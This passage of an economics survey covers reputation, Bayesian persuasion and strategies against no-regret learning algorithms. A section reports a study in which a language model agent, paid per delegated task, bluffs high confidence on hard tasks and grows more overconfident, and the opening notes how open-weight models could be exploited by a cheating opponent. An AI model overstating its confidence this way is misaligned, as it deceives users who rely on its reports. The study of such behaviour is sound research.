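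Long interactions cause a different problem. At first, the open-weight models' internal estimates change with new evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10 of the two-action games, the match has fallen to less than half its initial level, and the models react too little to what they see. The first and most recent moves are also easier to recover from Llama's internal activity than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. They didn't test such an opponent, but the risk matters because the earlier theorems' limits on customers' mistakes assume that customers follow Bayes' rule in every round. A player that updates too little may be slower to trust a good firm and to notice a bad one.

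## How a long-lived sender persuades short-lived receivers

A long-run player can influence others through its actions, such as supplying high quality or fighting a rival, or by choosing what to tell them. Work on Bayesian persuasion shows how much a sender can gain by choosing what to report, even when the receiver knows exactly how the reports are made.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both of them know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. (If she is indifferent, she is assumed to convict.)

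With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent. But the prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, so he can choose a less reliable investigation. Suppose it reports every guilty defendant as guilty, along with a fraction x of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it then accuses 30 guilty people and 70x innocent ones. The judge convicts the accused as long as

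30 ≥ 70x, which means x ≤ 3/7

When x is 3/7, the investigation accuses 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

No other investigation gets more convictions. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief in guilt after the report must average 30 per cent, the same as before it. With this investigation, her belief is 50 per cent for the 60 accused defendants and zero for the other 40, which averages to 30. She convicts only when her belief is at least 50 per cent, so if she convicted more than 60 defendants in 100, her average belief would be above 30 per cent.

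The judge's beliefs are therefore correct on average. She thinks each defendant the investigation implicates has an even chance of being guilty, and half of them are. She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Even so, the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. They are right 70 times in 100, as they would be if she acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor gives the judge barely enough reason to convict, much as the firm that supplied high quality just over half the time gave its customers barely enough reason to buy premium. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is typical of a sender's best rule. The receiver takes the action the sender likes least only when she is certain that it is right, and when she is uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions.

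The result depends on the assumption that the sender cannot distort or hide the outcome of the investigation. In the example, the law requires the prosecutor to report it in full. If he could report whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him and acquit. Theorists call free, unverifiable messages cheap talk, and an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores them a babbling equilibrium.

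### Repetition in place of a legal duty

Suppose now that the prosecutor knows whether each defendant is guilty and can say what he likes. He brings one case after another, each before a new judge who cares only about her own verdict. After each verdict, everyone learns whether the defendant was guilty. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) ask whether the prosecutor's fear that future judges will ignore him can replace the legal duty.

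Repetition can make an honest prosecutor credible. Judges believe him until his first lie and ignore him from then on, so a patient prosecutor tells the truth and wins 30 per cent of his cases. He can't win 60 per cent this way, because he faces the same limit as the firm that tossed a coin when customers saw only its products. Each false accusation must lose him as much in later cases as it gains him now, so he does no better than if he cleared every innocent defendant.

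Best and Quigley show that, for a given reporting rule, a sender's average payoff can be no higher than

sum over states of (probability of the state) × (lowest payoff from any message used in that state)

A state here is the fact the sender knows, such as guilt or innocence. Under the 3/7 rule, the sender always gets a conviction when the defendant is guilty, but the sender's lowest payoff when the defendant is innocent is 0. The limit is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.30, and no other rule gives a higher one.

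With a full public record, a patient sender can match the payoff of a legally bound sender only if the receivers learn the truth after every round and the sender's ideal rule assigns one message to each state, without randomizing. Several states may share a message.

Suppose that of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, 30 are innocent but were at the scene, and 40 are innocent and were elsewhere. Only the prosecutor knows who was at the scene, but everyone can check after the verdict. He can make it his rule to accuse everyone who was there. Half of those he accuses are guilty, so judges convict all 60. If he ever accuses someone who was elsewhere, later judges will know he broke his rule, and the threat that they will ignore him is enough to make him follow it.

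If the cases don't divide so neatly, the sender can add a random element that others can check later. In Best and Quigley's version, a seller shakes a coin in a cup and looks at it before describing a product, and the customer sees the coin only after deciding whether to buy. Similarly, a prosecutor could draw one of seven numbered cards before each trial and accuse an innocent defendant only if he draws 1, 2 or 3. If he has to reveal the card after the verdict, later judges can check whether he followed the rule, and he can again get 60 per cent of defendants convicted.

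Mistakes in the feedback lower the prosecutor's payoff even if he is honest. Suppose that judges learn the truth only from an appeal court that is right with probability p. To deter a false accusation, each finding that he accused an innocent person must cost him 1/p in later convictions. The court also sometimes wrongly clears a guilty person, so an honest prosecutor averages

0.3 × [1 − (1 − p)/p]

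This is 0.27 if the court is right nine times in ten and 0.15 if it is right two times in three.

### Less detailed records

The sender can do better if receivers know less about the past. Best and Quigley describe a "review aggregator" that shows receivers only whether the sender's rating is good or bad. A clerk could rate the prosecutor, for example, by counting the appeal court's findings against him over a long series of cases. If the count were not much higher than the 3/7 rule would produce, he would keep his good rating for another series. Otherwise, he would have a bad rating for a fixed number of cases, and judges would ignore him.

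In a long series, luck and the court's errors nearly average out, so a prosecutor who keeps to the rule rarely fails the test. Judges also must not know when the next test is due or how many findings there have been, because a prosecutor who was well within the limit near the end of a series would accuse everyone, and a judge who knew he was in that position would acquit. A judge who knows only that the prosecutor's rating is good has to rely on his average conduct, and on average his accusations are just reliable enough for her to convict. With a suitable test, a patient prosecutor can get as close to 60 per cent as he likes, even if the appeal court makes mistakes.

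The later journal article, *Persuasion for the long run*, states the result more broadly. With a coarse public record, the sender can achieve any communication outcome he prefers to one-shot cheap talk, without punishments that lower payoffs along the way.

The coarse record may hurt the receivers. When the full record was public and accurate, the prosecutor could do no better than tell the truth, and judges who faced an honest prosecutor were always right. The coarse record lets him go back to the 3/7 rule, under which they are right only 70 per cent of the time. Best and Quigley say that when reviews are nearly perfect, a platform of this kind will almost certainly help sellers and hurt their customers. When reviews are very noisy, both sides are likely to gain, because even a full record would give customers hardly any reason to trust sellers.

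Best and Quigley also discuss a 2002 rule that made American investment brokers publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The proportion of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 per cent to 51 per cent almost immediately, and to 42 per cent by the following year. Share prices also began to respond more to "buy" recommendations. This fits the idea that a summary can make reports more credible, although the rule also gave clients new information about recommendations to others.

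### A reputation for limited dishonesty

A sender can also get past the 0.30 limit if receivers are slightly unsure what kind of sender they face. By the general reputation theorem, a very patient prosecutor can count on convictions in nearly 60 per cent of cases if judges think he might be committed to accusing innocent defendants slightly less than three times in seven. The theorem doesn't determine how he will behave. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) describes his behaviour in the sender's best equilibrium, using a model in which receivers learn the truth after every round.

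Suppose the committed type accuses every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in five. An ordinary prosecutor also accuses all the guilty, so judges learn about his type only from the innocent cases. If his reputation is very high, he accuses every innocent defendant, and the judges still convict. If it is moderate, he accuses some innocent defendants and clears others, because the effect on his reputation makes him indifferent between the two. If it is low, the damage to his reputation isn't enough to stop him from lying more often, so there has to be an additional penalty, such as a chance that judges stop listening to him.

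As the prosecutor becomes more patient, the moderate range grows to cover nearly all reputations. In that range, he accuses close to 3/7 of innocent defendants, even though the type he imitates accuses only 1/5 of them. His payoff still stays below 0.60 because his reputation gradually declines.

To find that payoff, Mathevet and colleagues consider a prosecutor who keeps his reputation steady instead. Since he is indifferent between accusing and clearing an innocent defendant, this must earn him the same as his equilibrium plan. If judges expect an ordinary prosecutor to accuse 3/7 of the innocent, then clearing one multiplies the odds that he is the committed type by (4/5)/(4/7), or 1.4. Accusing one multiplies them by (1/5)/(3/7), or about 0.47. The two effects balance if he accuses a fraction f of the innocent, where

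f = log 1.4 / [log 1.4 + log (15/7)] = 0.31

He then wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.31, or about 51 per cent, of his cases. In equilibrium he accuses about 43 per cent of innocent defendants, so he wins nearly 60 per cent of his cases early on. He eventually loses his reputation, and after that he can average no more than 30 per cent. If the committed type accuses two in five innocent defendants, his overall win rate rises to 59 per cent, because judges take much longer to tell the two types apart.

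Mathevet and colleagues show that, for any fixed level of patience, a sender gains almost nothing by imitating a type whose rule is too close to the ideal of 3/7. The committed and ordinary types then behave so similarly that an honest report barely improves the sender's reputation, and he gets little more than 0.30 unless judges are already almost certain that he is the committed type. In one of their numerical examples, with a δ of 0.9 or 0.95, a sender does better by imitating a type that lies 20 per cent of the time than one that lies 30 per cent, at every reputation up to 0.85. At a δ of 0.999, he does better by imitating the less honest type.

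Some of these results rely on patterns that were checked by computer for many parameter values but not proved. One is that the sender's best payoff always rises with his reputation. Another, assumed for very patient senders, is that a sender with a better reputation lies more often.

### Senders who dislike lying

A type committed to an exact probability of lying may seem artificial. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei 2023) replaces it with ordinary senders who dislike lying to different degrees. Suppose a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor and telling a lie lowers his payoff by c. If c is below 1, he would still lie whenever judges believed him. If the judges know c, his average payoff can't exceed 0.30, however patient he is.

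If they are unsure of c, he may do better, because a prosecutor who clears an innocent defendant looks like one with a higher cost of lying. Let C be the highest cost that the judges consider possible, and suppose that it is below 1. In the best equilibrium for a very patient sender with cost c, his payoff approaches

p × [1 + (C − c) / (2p + C(1 − 2p))]

where p is the probability of the state in which the truth helps him. For the prosecutor, p is 0.3. If lying costs him nothing, his best payoffs are as follows.

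| Highest lying cost that judges consider possible | Best average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Just under 1 | nearly 0.60 |

An extremely patient sender can take as long as he needs to build a reputation, so it doesn't matter how likely the judges think the highest cost is. A sender who really has the highest cost gets only 0.30, because he has no more trustworthy type to imitate.

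These are the sender's highest equilibrium payoffs, so this result, unlike the reputation theorem, doesn't rule out much worse equilibria. More honest types don't always help. Suppose some senders have a cost of lying above 1, so they prefer to tell the truth even when a lie would be believed. If the sender can only recommend a verdict, Pei finds that the less honest types can reach their full payoff only if the highest possible cost is below some cutoff. If a type that never lies is possible, the other honest types can do well by copying it, so they will not share a reputation with senders who sometimes lie.

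### Promises and hidden facts

In these models, later receivers learn whether past reports were true. In practice, it may be hard to check what a firm knew about its costs but easy to check whether it kept a promise. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies a long-run player who announces each round what it will do. The short-run players see the current announcement and whether the long-run player kept its word in the past.

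Their example is a firm for which high quality is cheap to supply half the time and expensive the other half. If customers trust the firm, supplying high quality earns it 1 when quality is cheap and −1 when it is expensive, so a firm known for always supplying high quality averages 0. A firm known for keeping its word can instead promise high quality when it is cheap and announce low quality when it is expensive. Customers stay away when it announces low quality, and it earns 0, so its average is 0.5.

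Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient firm can secure nearly this payoff in every equilibrium if customers think it may be an honest type that keeps its word whenever possible. The result requires some rounds in which the firm can supply only high quality and others in which it can supply only low quality. For example, an inspection might force it to supply high quality, and illness might prevent it from doing so. Without such rounds, the honest type might never promise high quality, and customers would then take any such promise as a sign of dishonesty. When it makes a promise, the firm must also nearly always know what it will be able to supply.

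Here too, a longer record can hurt the long-run player. If customers saw every past announcement and action, then to look honest the firm would have to make the kinds of promises an honest firm would make, as well as keep them. Customers also might not trust a firm known only for describing the facts truthfully, because it could always tell the truth about its costs and still supply low quality.

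The prosecutor's problem is harder if nobody finds out which defendants were guilty. Later judges can then see that he accused 60 per cent of defendants, but not how many of those were guilty. He might have accused all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent, or picked 60 per cent at random, in which case an accusation would carry no information about guilt. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies when a record of actions, without the facts behind them, can support a reputation.

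Whether judges can trust a sender based only on the percentage of defendants he accuses depends on his preferences. A prosecutor who cares only about convictions doesn't mind whom he accuses, so judges have no particular reason to think he accuses the guilty first. But suppose he slightly dislikes lying. If three of every ten defendants are guilty, the 3/7 rule makes him lie about three innocent people. If he instead accuses six at random, he lies about 5.4 people on average, accusing 4.2 who are innocent and clearing 1.2 who are guilty. The 3/7 rule involves the fewest lies of any way to accuse 60 per cent of defendants. Judges can work this out, so the percentage is enough for them to trust him. Even if he dislikes lying only very slightly, a patient sender can get close to the full persuasion payoff, provided that judges give some probability to the corresponding committed type.

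Luo and Wolitzky find the same principle in deterrence. Suppose a long-run player gets a signal of whether a short-run opponent has attacked, which is right 95 per cent of the time, and then decides whether to fight. Later opponents see whether it fought but not the signal. Fighting after a sign of attack costs the long-run player 0.3. If fighting without such a sign costs more, opponents conclude that it fights in response to attacks, and a patient player can secure a payoff of 0.95. If fighting without such a sign costs less than 0.3, past fights don't deter anyone, because opponents expect an ordinary player to fight more readily when nobody has attacked. The long-run player's payoff is then only about 0.34 if a committed type is very unlikely.

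### Receivers who doubt or bargain

A sender who is bound to a rule may still have trouble convincing receivers that the rule is informative. Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, studies a seller who commits to a quality test and buyers who suspect the results may be meaningless. The buyers trust the test at first but stop if a meaningless test would explain their experience sufficiently better than an informative one.

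In a market where 30 per cent of products are good, buyers buy only if a product has at least an even chance of being good. As with the prosecutor, the seller's best test in a single round passes every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones, or 60 per cent of all products. A meaningless test with the same pass rate would pass 60 per cent of each kind. Each good purchase therefore multiplies buyers' odds that the test is meaningless by 0.6, and each bad purchase multiplies them by 1.4. Even under the seller's best test, half of all purchases are bad. If buyers stop trusting the test, they stop buying and see no further evidence that could change their minds.

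Suppose buyers stop believing the seller once their experience is more than 1.2 times as likely under a meaningless test as under the seller's test. One bad purchase at the start is enough to make them stop, and the chance that they eventually stop is above one half. A very patient seller therefore averages less than 0.30 with this test. He does better with a test that always reveals the truth, because he earns 0.30 in every round and buyers never stop believing him. If the buyers' threshold is 2 instead, the chance that they ever stop is below one half, and the seller earns more with the less honest test than with the fully honest one.

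The seller has to worry about this only because buyers find out what they bought. Suppose that, in the prosecutor's case, the truth comes out after acquittals but never after convictions. Everyone the judges acquit turns out to be innocent, so the investigation looks reliable, and nobody discovers the wrongful convictions. Ko shows that receivers never lose faith in cases like this, so the one-shot rule remains best for the sender.

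In all these models, the sender chooses a rule and the receiver can only react. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let both sides make commitments and treat persuasion as a negotiation over the reporting rule. They separate two advantages the sender has, having information and making the first offer, and find that most of his power comes from making the first offer.

The prosecutor example shows why. If the judge could announce in advance that she will acquit everyone unless the investigation always reveals the truth, the prosecutor would choose such an investigation, because he would get convictions for 30 per cent of defendants instead of none. The judge's verdicts would then always be correct. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of a fair agreement, gives the same result. Per 100 defendants, he gets 30 more convictions and she gets 30 more correct verdicts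 than if she ignored him.

A short-run judge wouldn't carry out that threat on her own, just as a short-run customer wouldn't refuse the premium product to make the firm treat later customers better. She would need something to bind her, such as a legal standard of proof.

Lin and colleagues check their framework with two language models, GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They first test the models on problems with known solutions, then ask them to solve persuasion games. The models' answers agree with the theory. This is limited support, because it shows that the models can work out what the theory recommends, not that people or AI systems negotiate this way in practice.

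### An AI agent that overstates its confidence

A user who asks an AI agent for help may have to rely on the agent's own estimate of whether it will succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that is paid whenever the user delegates a task, even if the agent fails. For each task, the agent learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays the agent to try the task or does it herself, which takes more effort but always works.

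The user doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or strategic. Like the motorists in the mechanic example, the user sees how the agent performs only by hiring it. In the theory and the main experiment, the user is a mathematical rule that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and delegates whenever this is better for the current task, so it is a short-run player with a perfect memory.

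Arghal and colleagues analyze a two-round game and prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation. How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would keep trusting it after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would lose her trust, it bluffs on every hard task only when it cares enough about the current payment compared with the next one, and otherwise bluffs on only some. It may also hide its confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

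To test this, the researchers put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true probability of success, so that it couldn't misreport by mistake. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the current payment, the model bluffed on 56 per cent of hard tasks by claiming high confidence. It also claimed high confidence on 98 per cent of easy tasks, so it rarely understated its confidence.

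It still bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, it bluffed 72 per cent of the time. It was also more willing to bluff when the current payment mattered more, even when its reputation was secure enough that this should have made no difference.

The researchers traced these departures to the model's predictions about the user. They asked it to estimate its earnings from each report, and when the two estimates differed, it chose the report with the higher estimate 95 per cent of the time. But when the user was certain to accept a confident report, the model put the chance that she would at only 68 per cent on average. When its next payment was guaranteed, it estimated that it would earn only 44 per cent of that amount. If the model predicted the user's behaviour more accurately and otherwise made decisions in the same way, it would probably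 bluff more.

In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chance of being right.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model was already overconfident without an incentive to win work, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy doubled in the game. Its confidence also became less useful for judging which answers were right. The experiments gave one model an explicit incentive, so they can't show how often AI products in everyday use behave like this. The researchers argue that such an incentive could arise unintentionally, because training on human feedback can teach models to manipulate or flatter users.

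They also calculate that a user who took the reports in the main experiment at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Information that the reports no longer contain accounts for 71 per cent of that loss, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed would lose about 48 per cent of the possible gain. The prosecutor's judge was in a similar position, since knowing the prosecutor's rule didn't tell her which of the accused were innocent.

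More capable agents would reduce the harm but not remove it. If all agents were strategic, a trusting user would be better off doing everything herself unless more than 64 per cent of them had high ability. Even if they all had high ability, she would lose 36 per cent of the possible gain.

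## How learning algorithms can be steered by a patient opponent

The short-run players discussed so far predict what the other side will do and respond to that. Many automated systems, such as programs that bid for advertising space, do something simpler. They track what each action has earned, or would have earned, and shift towards the actions with the best record. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, point out that such a buyer cares about the future in one way, because it values learning which bids work. But it never considers how its bids today will change what the seller does tomorrow.

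### Regret

Computer scientists judge a learning rule by its regret, which compares what it earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent:

regret = max over b of [ sum over t of u(aₜ, b) ] − sum over t of u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here aₜ is the opponent's action in round t, bₜ is the learner's, and u is the learner's payoff. Suppose a customer in the product-choice game buys basic 100 times and the firm supplies high quality in 60 of those rounds. She earns 160. Buying premium every time would have earned her 180, so her regret is 20. A learning rule is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

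The most obvious rule, always choosing the action with the highest total so far, fails this test. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives an example with two actions in which the better one keeps changing. The rule always picks the wrong one and earns nothing, while sticking with either action would have earned a payoff about half the time. Any rule that never randomizes has this weakness, because an opponent can predict its next choice.

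A standard remedy is exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(1 + ε)^(the action's total payoff so far / h)

where h is the largest possible payoff and ε is a small number that sets how fast the rule learns. With a suitable ε, a customer who follows this rule in the product-choice game for a million rounds has an expected regret of at most about 0.005 per round.

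Exponential weights is one of many mean-based rules, which nearly always play whichever action has done best so far. More exactly, a rule is mean-based if, whenever an action's total payoff trails another's by more than γ times the length of the game, the rule plays that action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Braverman and colleagues introduced the term and showed that it covers several of the most common no-regret rules.

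A learner can have low regret and still play badly in many rounds. Suppose the firm supplies high quality for 500 rounds and low quality for the next 500. Premium beats basic by 1 in each of the early rounds and loses to it by 1 in each of the later ones, so premium has the higher cumulative payoff until the end. A mean-based customer therefore buys premium in almost every round and earns about 1,500. Always buying basic would also have earned 1,500, so she has no regret, even though she bought premium hundreds of times after the firm switched to low quality. A customer who predicted each round correctly would have earned 2,000. The firm averages about 2.5 per round, its mixed Stackelberg payoff, without randomizing.

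### What every no-regret learner concedes

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove that a long-run player can get at least about its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner. They count all rounds equally, allow mixed commitments, and assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. They also assume that the learner has no weakly dominated actions, meaning actions for which some other action or mixture is always at least as good.

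In the proof, the long-run player uses its ideal mixture in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly best for the learner. Every other response then adds a fixed amount to the learner's regret. Since total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the share of rounds with these other responses shrinks toward zero.

In the product-choice game, the firm must choose the size of this adjustment. The table uses the regret bound for exponential weights over a million rounds.

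| Probability of high quality | Premium's advantage over basic | Share of basic purchases at most | Firm's average payoff at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 25% | 1.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.5% | 2.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.0% | 2.23 |

Customers who reasoned about the firm conceded more than 2 only if they suspected it might be committed. The firm can get more than 2 from a learner without this suspicion, because the learner responds to how well its past actions have done and has no theory of the firm.

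### Building up a record and then using it

Deng and colleagues also prove that a learner with only two actions never concedes more than the Stackelberg payoff, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. The firm therefore can't get above 2.5 by timing its quality cleverly. With three actions, a mean-based learner can lose much more. Their example is the following game, where the long-run player chooses Up or Down and its payoff comes first. (The 0.01 stands for a small number that in their proof depends on the learning rule.)

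| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The long-run player would like to play Down against Right, which earns it 2. But if it commits to Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the long-run player gets −2. If it commits to Down half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. Its Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

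Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the long-run player chooses Up for the first 500 and Down for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always chooses the action with the highest total so far.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 506 | −1 | −494 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right |
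| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | game over |

During the first half, the learner comes to favor Left, and Middle's total falls to −500. When the long-run player switches to Down, the learner soon gives up Left. Middle is now the best response, but its total reaches zero only as the game ends, so the learner plays Right. The long-run player then earns 2 in nearly every round of the second half. Its total over the whole game is about 990, or roughly 1 per round. Deng and colleagues show that the same two-step plan earns about this much against any mean-based learner, so the long-run player doesn't need to know which of these rules the learner uses.

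The learner ends with a total of about zero, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has essentially no regret. A player who predicted each round correctly would have switched from Left to Middle and earned 505, and the long-run player would have lost 1,000 by following the plan.

The plan uses up the record it created. If the long-run player then returned to Up, the learner would keep playing Right for nearly 50,000 rounds before switching back to Left, and the long-run player would lose 2 in each of those rounds. A longer game requires a longer first phase, so the long-run player has to know roughly when play will end.

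### A stricter kind of regret

In this example, ordinary regret misses the learner's mistake because it only compares the learner's choices with playing the same action every round. Swap regret treats each action separately. It measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing, say, every Right with Middle and leaving its other choices alone, which here is nearly 500. A rule is no-swap-regret if the gain per round from the best set of such replacements shrinks to zero.

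Deng and colleagues prove that a long-run player can't average more than its Stackelberg payoff per round against a no-swap-regret learner, again apart from a negligible amount. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the long-run player chose Up and Down in some proportion. If the learner has no swap regret, Right must be a best response to that mixture, or very nearly. So the long-run player's average payoff over these rounds is what it would get by committing to that mixture, and this can't exceed the Stackelberg payoff. The same holds for the rounds with Left and Middle, so it holds for the whole game.

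This also explains why a learner with only two actions is safe. The possible swaps are to replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both at once. The gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains, and ordinary regret already limits each of those.

Against a no-swap-regret learner, a long-run player has little reason to vary its play over time. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that such a player does nearly as well as possible by using a mixture close to its Stackelberg mixture in every round. It can still gain the full value of commitment, so a firm can average nearly 2.5 against a no-swap-regret customer. No-swap-regret rules are practical in small games. For games where swap regret is too hard to minimize, *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) describes a weaker property that is enough to prevent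 manipulation.

### Selling to a buyer who learns

The first results on exploiting such learners came from auctions. Braverman and colleagues consider a seller who offers the same buyer one item per round. In their example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time, for an average value of 0.5. A seller who posts the same price every round can earn at most 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

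Suppose instead that the seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds to anyone who makes the high bid, and then charges 1 for it. The buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate record for each of the three values.

| Value of the item | Gain per purchase while free | Gain per purchase at a price of 1 | Buys until round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1,200 |
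| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,200 |

The seller earns 200 from rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 from the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of 400 instead of 300. When the item is worth 0.5, the buyer's losses in the second half of the game cancel its gains from the first.

The seller can get as close as it likes to 600, the item's full value to the buyer, by offering more possible bids, each with its own free and expensive periods. Braverman and colleagues prove this for any mean-based buyer and any distribution of values. The seller can fix the prices in advance and doesn't need to know the distribution.

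Braverman and colleagues argue that the buyer would know to stop overpaying only if it knew the seller's plan, since it can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. They find two ways to limit the buyer's losses. The first is to refuse to bid more than the item is worth, although in the example a seller who starts with a high minimum bid and lowers it later still earns 350. The second is for the buyer to compare its results at each value with what it would have earned by bidding as it did at lower values. At a value of 0.5, it would have done better to stop at round 800, as it did at 0.25. A learning rule that leaves no regret of this kind limits the seller to the revenue from the best fixed price.

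Braverman and colleagues admit that the auction extracting the full value is unnatural. As evidence that the question matters in practice, they cite an earlier study of advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing, whose bids were mostly consistent with no-regret learning. That study didn't establish which rules the advertisers used, so it doesn't show that sellers could exploit them in this way.

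### Several learners at once

With several buyers, a seller who wants the full value must also sell each item to whoever values it most. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, show that this is possible when all the buyers are mean-based. Their seller alternates between two kinds of period. In the first, it runs an ordinary auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the buyers learn to favour a particular bid for each value. In the second, it adds large surcharges, and the buyers keep bidding as before because those bids still have the best record. Cai and colleagues don't intend the auction for practical use.

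A group of learners can still be manipulated even if each member has no swap regret. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) imagine sellers whose pricing programs all face the owner of an online marketplace. They call the programs jointly non-manipulable if the owner can do no better by changing its behaviour over time than by sticking to one mixed strategy. This is equivalent to having no swap regret for a single no-regret learner, but it is a stronger requirement for several learners who can't share a source of randomness. That is because their choices may be independent within each round and still be correlated over time, as when two programs both switch actions on alternate rounds.

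Collina and colleagues construct rules that protect the whole group, but every learner has to follow them and know the others' payoffs. The rules also require computing a Nash equilibrium among the learners in every round, which computer scientists believe is infeasible in large games. The paper proves that if this belief is correct, no efficient no-regret rules can provide the same protection in all games.

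### How hard the best plan is to find

Computation may also limit the long-run player. Deng and colleagues describe its task as a steering problem. The learner's running totals determine what it does next, and each action by the long-run player pushes those totals in some direction. The best plan is the most profitable route through the possible totals, but Deng and colleagues left open how to find it.

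Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, there is in general no efficient way to find the best plan against a learning algorithm. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, proved a first version of this result for learners that always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. Their proof left open whether an efficient method could find a plan that falls short of the best by only a negligible amount per round. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, ruled this out for learners that use exponential weights, showing that in some games any efficient method must fall short of the best plan by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

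*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to mean-based rules in general, as long as γ shrinks fast enough. The result holds even if the long-run player may randomize in every round and the comparison is only with the best plan that doesn't randomize. The proof builds a game around a network of points. The long-run player has to invest in a point before it can profit from it, much as it had to play Up before it could profit from Down. If it invests in two connected points, the learner switches to an action that gives the long-run player a payoff of zero. Finding a nearly optimal plan then amounts to finding a large set of points with no connections between them, which is known to be a hard problem.

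This gives learners little protection in practice. The result concerns the worst case, in games built for the purpose that grow with the horizon. It also concerns the best plan, while a long-run player may be content with a good one. The two-step plan in the earlier example needed almost no computation, and an efficient method for finding the Stackelberg mixture has existed since 2006.

Not knowing the learner's payoffs may be a more serious obstacle for the long-run player. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a 2023 result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli on games where the long-run player must find its Stackelberg mixture by trial and error. Against a mean-based learner this can take exponentially many rounds, because the learner's long memory makes it slow to react to each new experiment. The search is much faster against no-swap-regret learners.

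In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the long-run player can easily find a good plan but has little to win. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if it plays its best response to the learner's current mixture in each round, its payoff falls short of the best possible plan's by at most the learner's regret. That regret is also the most that any plan can earn above the value of the game, which is what the long-run player could secure against a perfect opponent. Their earlier paper, *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), studies how much of that small surplus the long-run player can collect.

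### Language models that shape each other's learning

Machine-learning researchers study the same kind of influence and call it opponent shaping. Two reinforcement-learning agents that each treat the other as a fixed part of the environment reliably end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A shaper instead chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the other agent learns.

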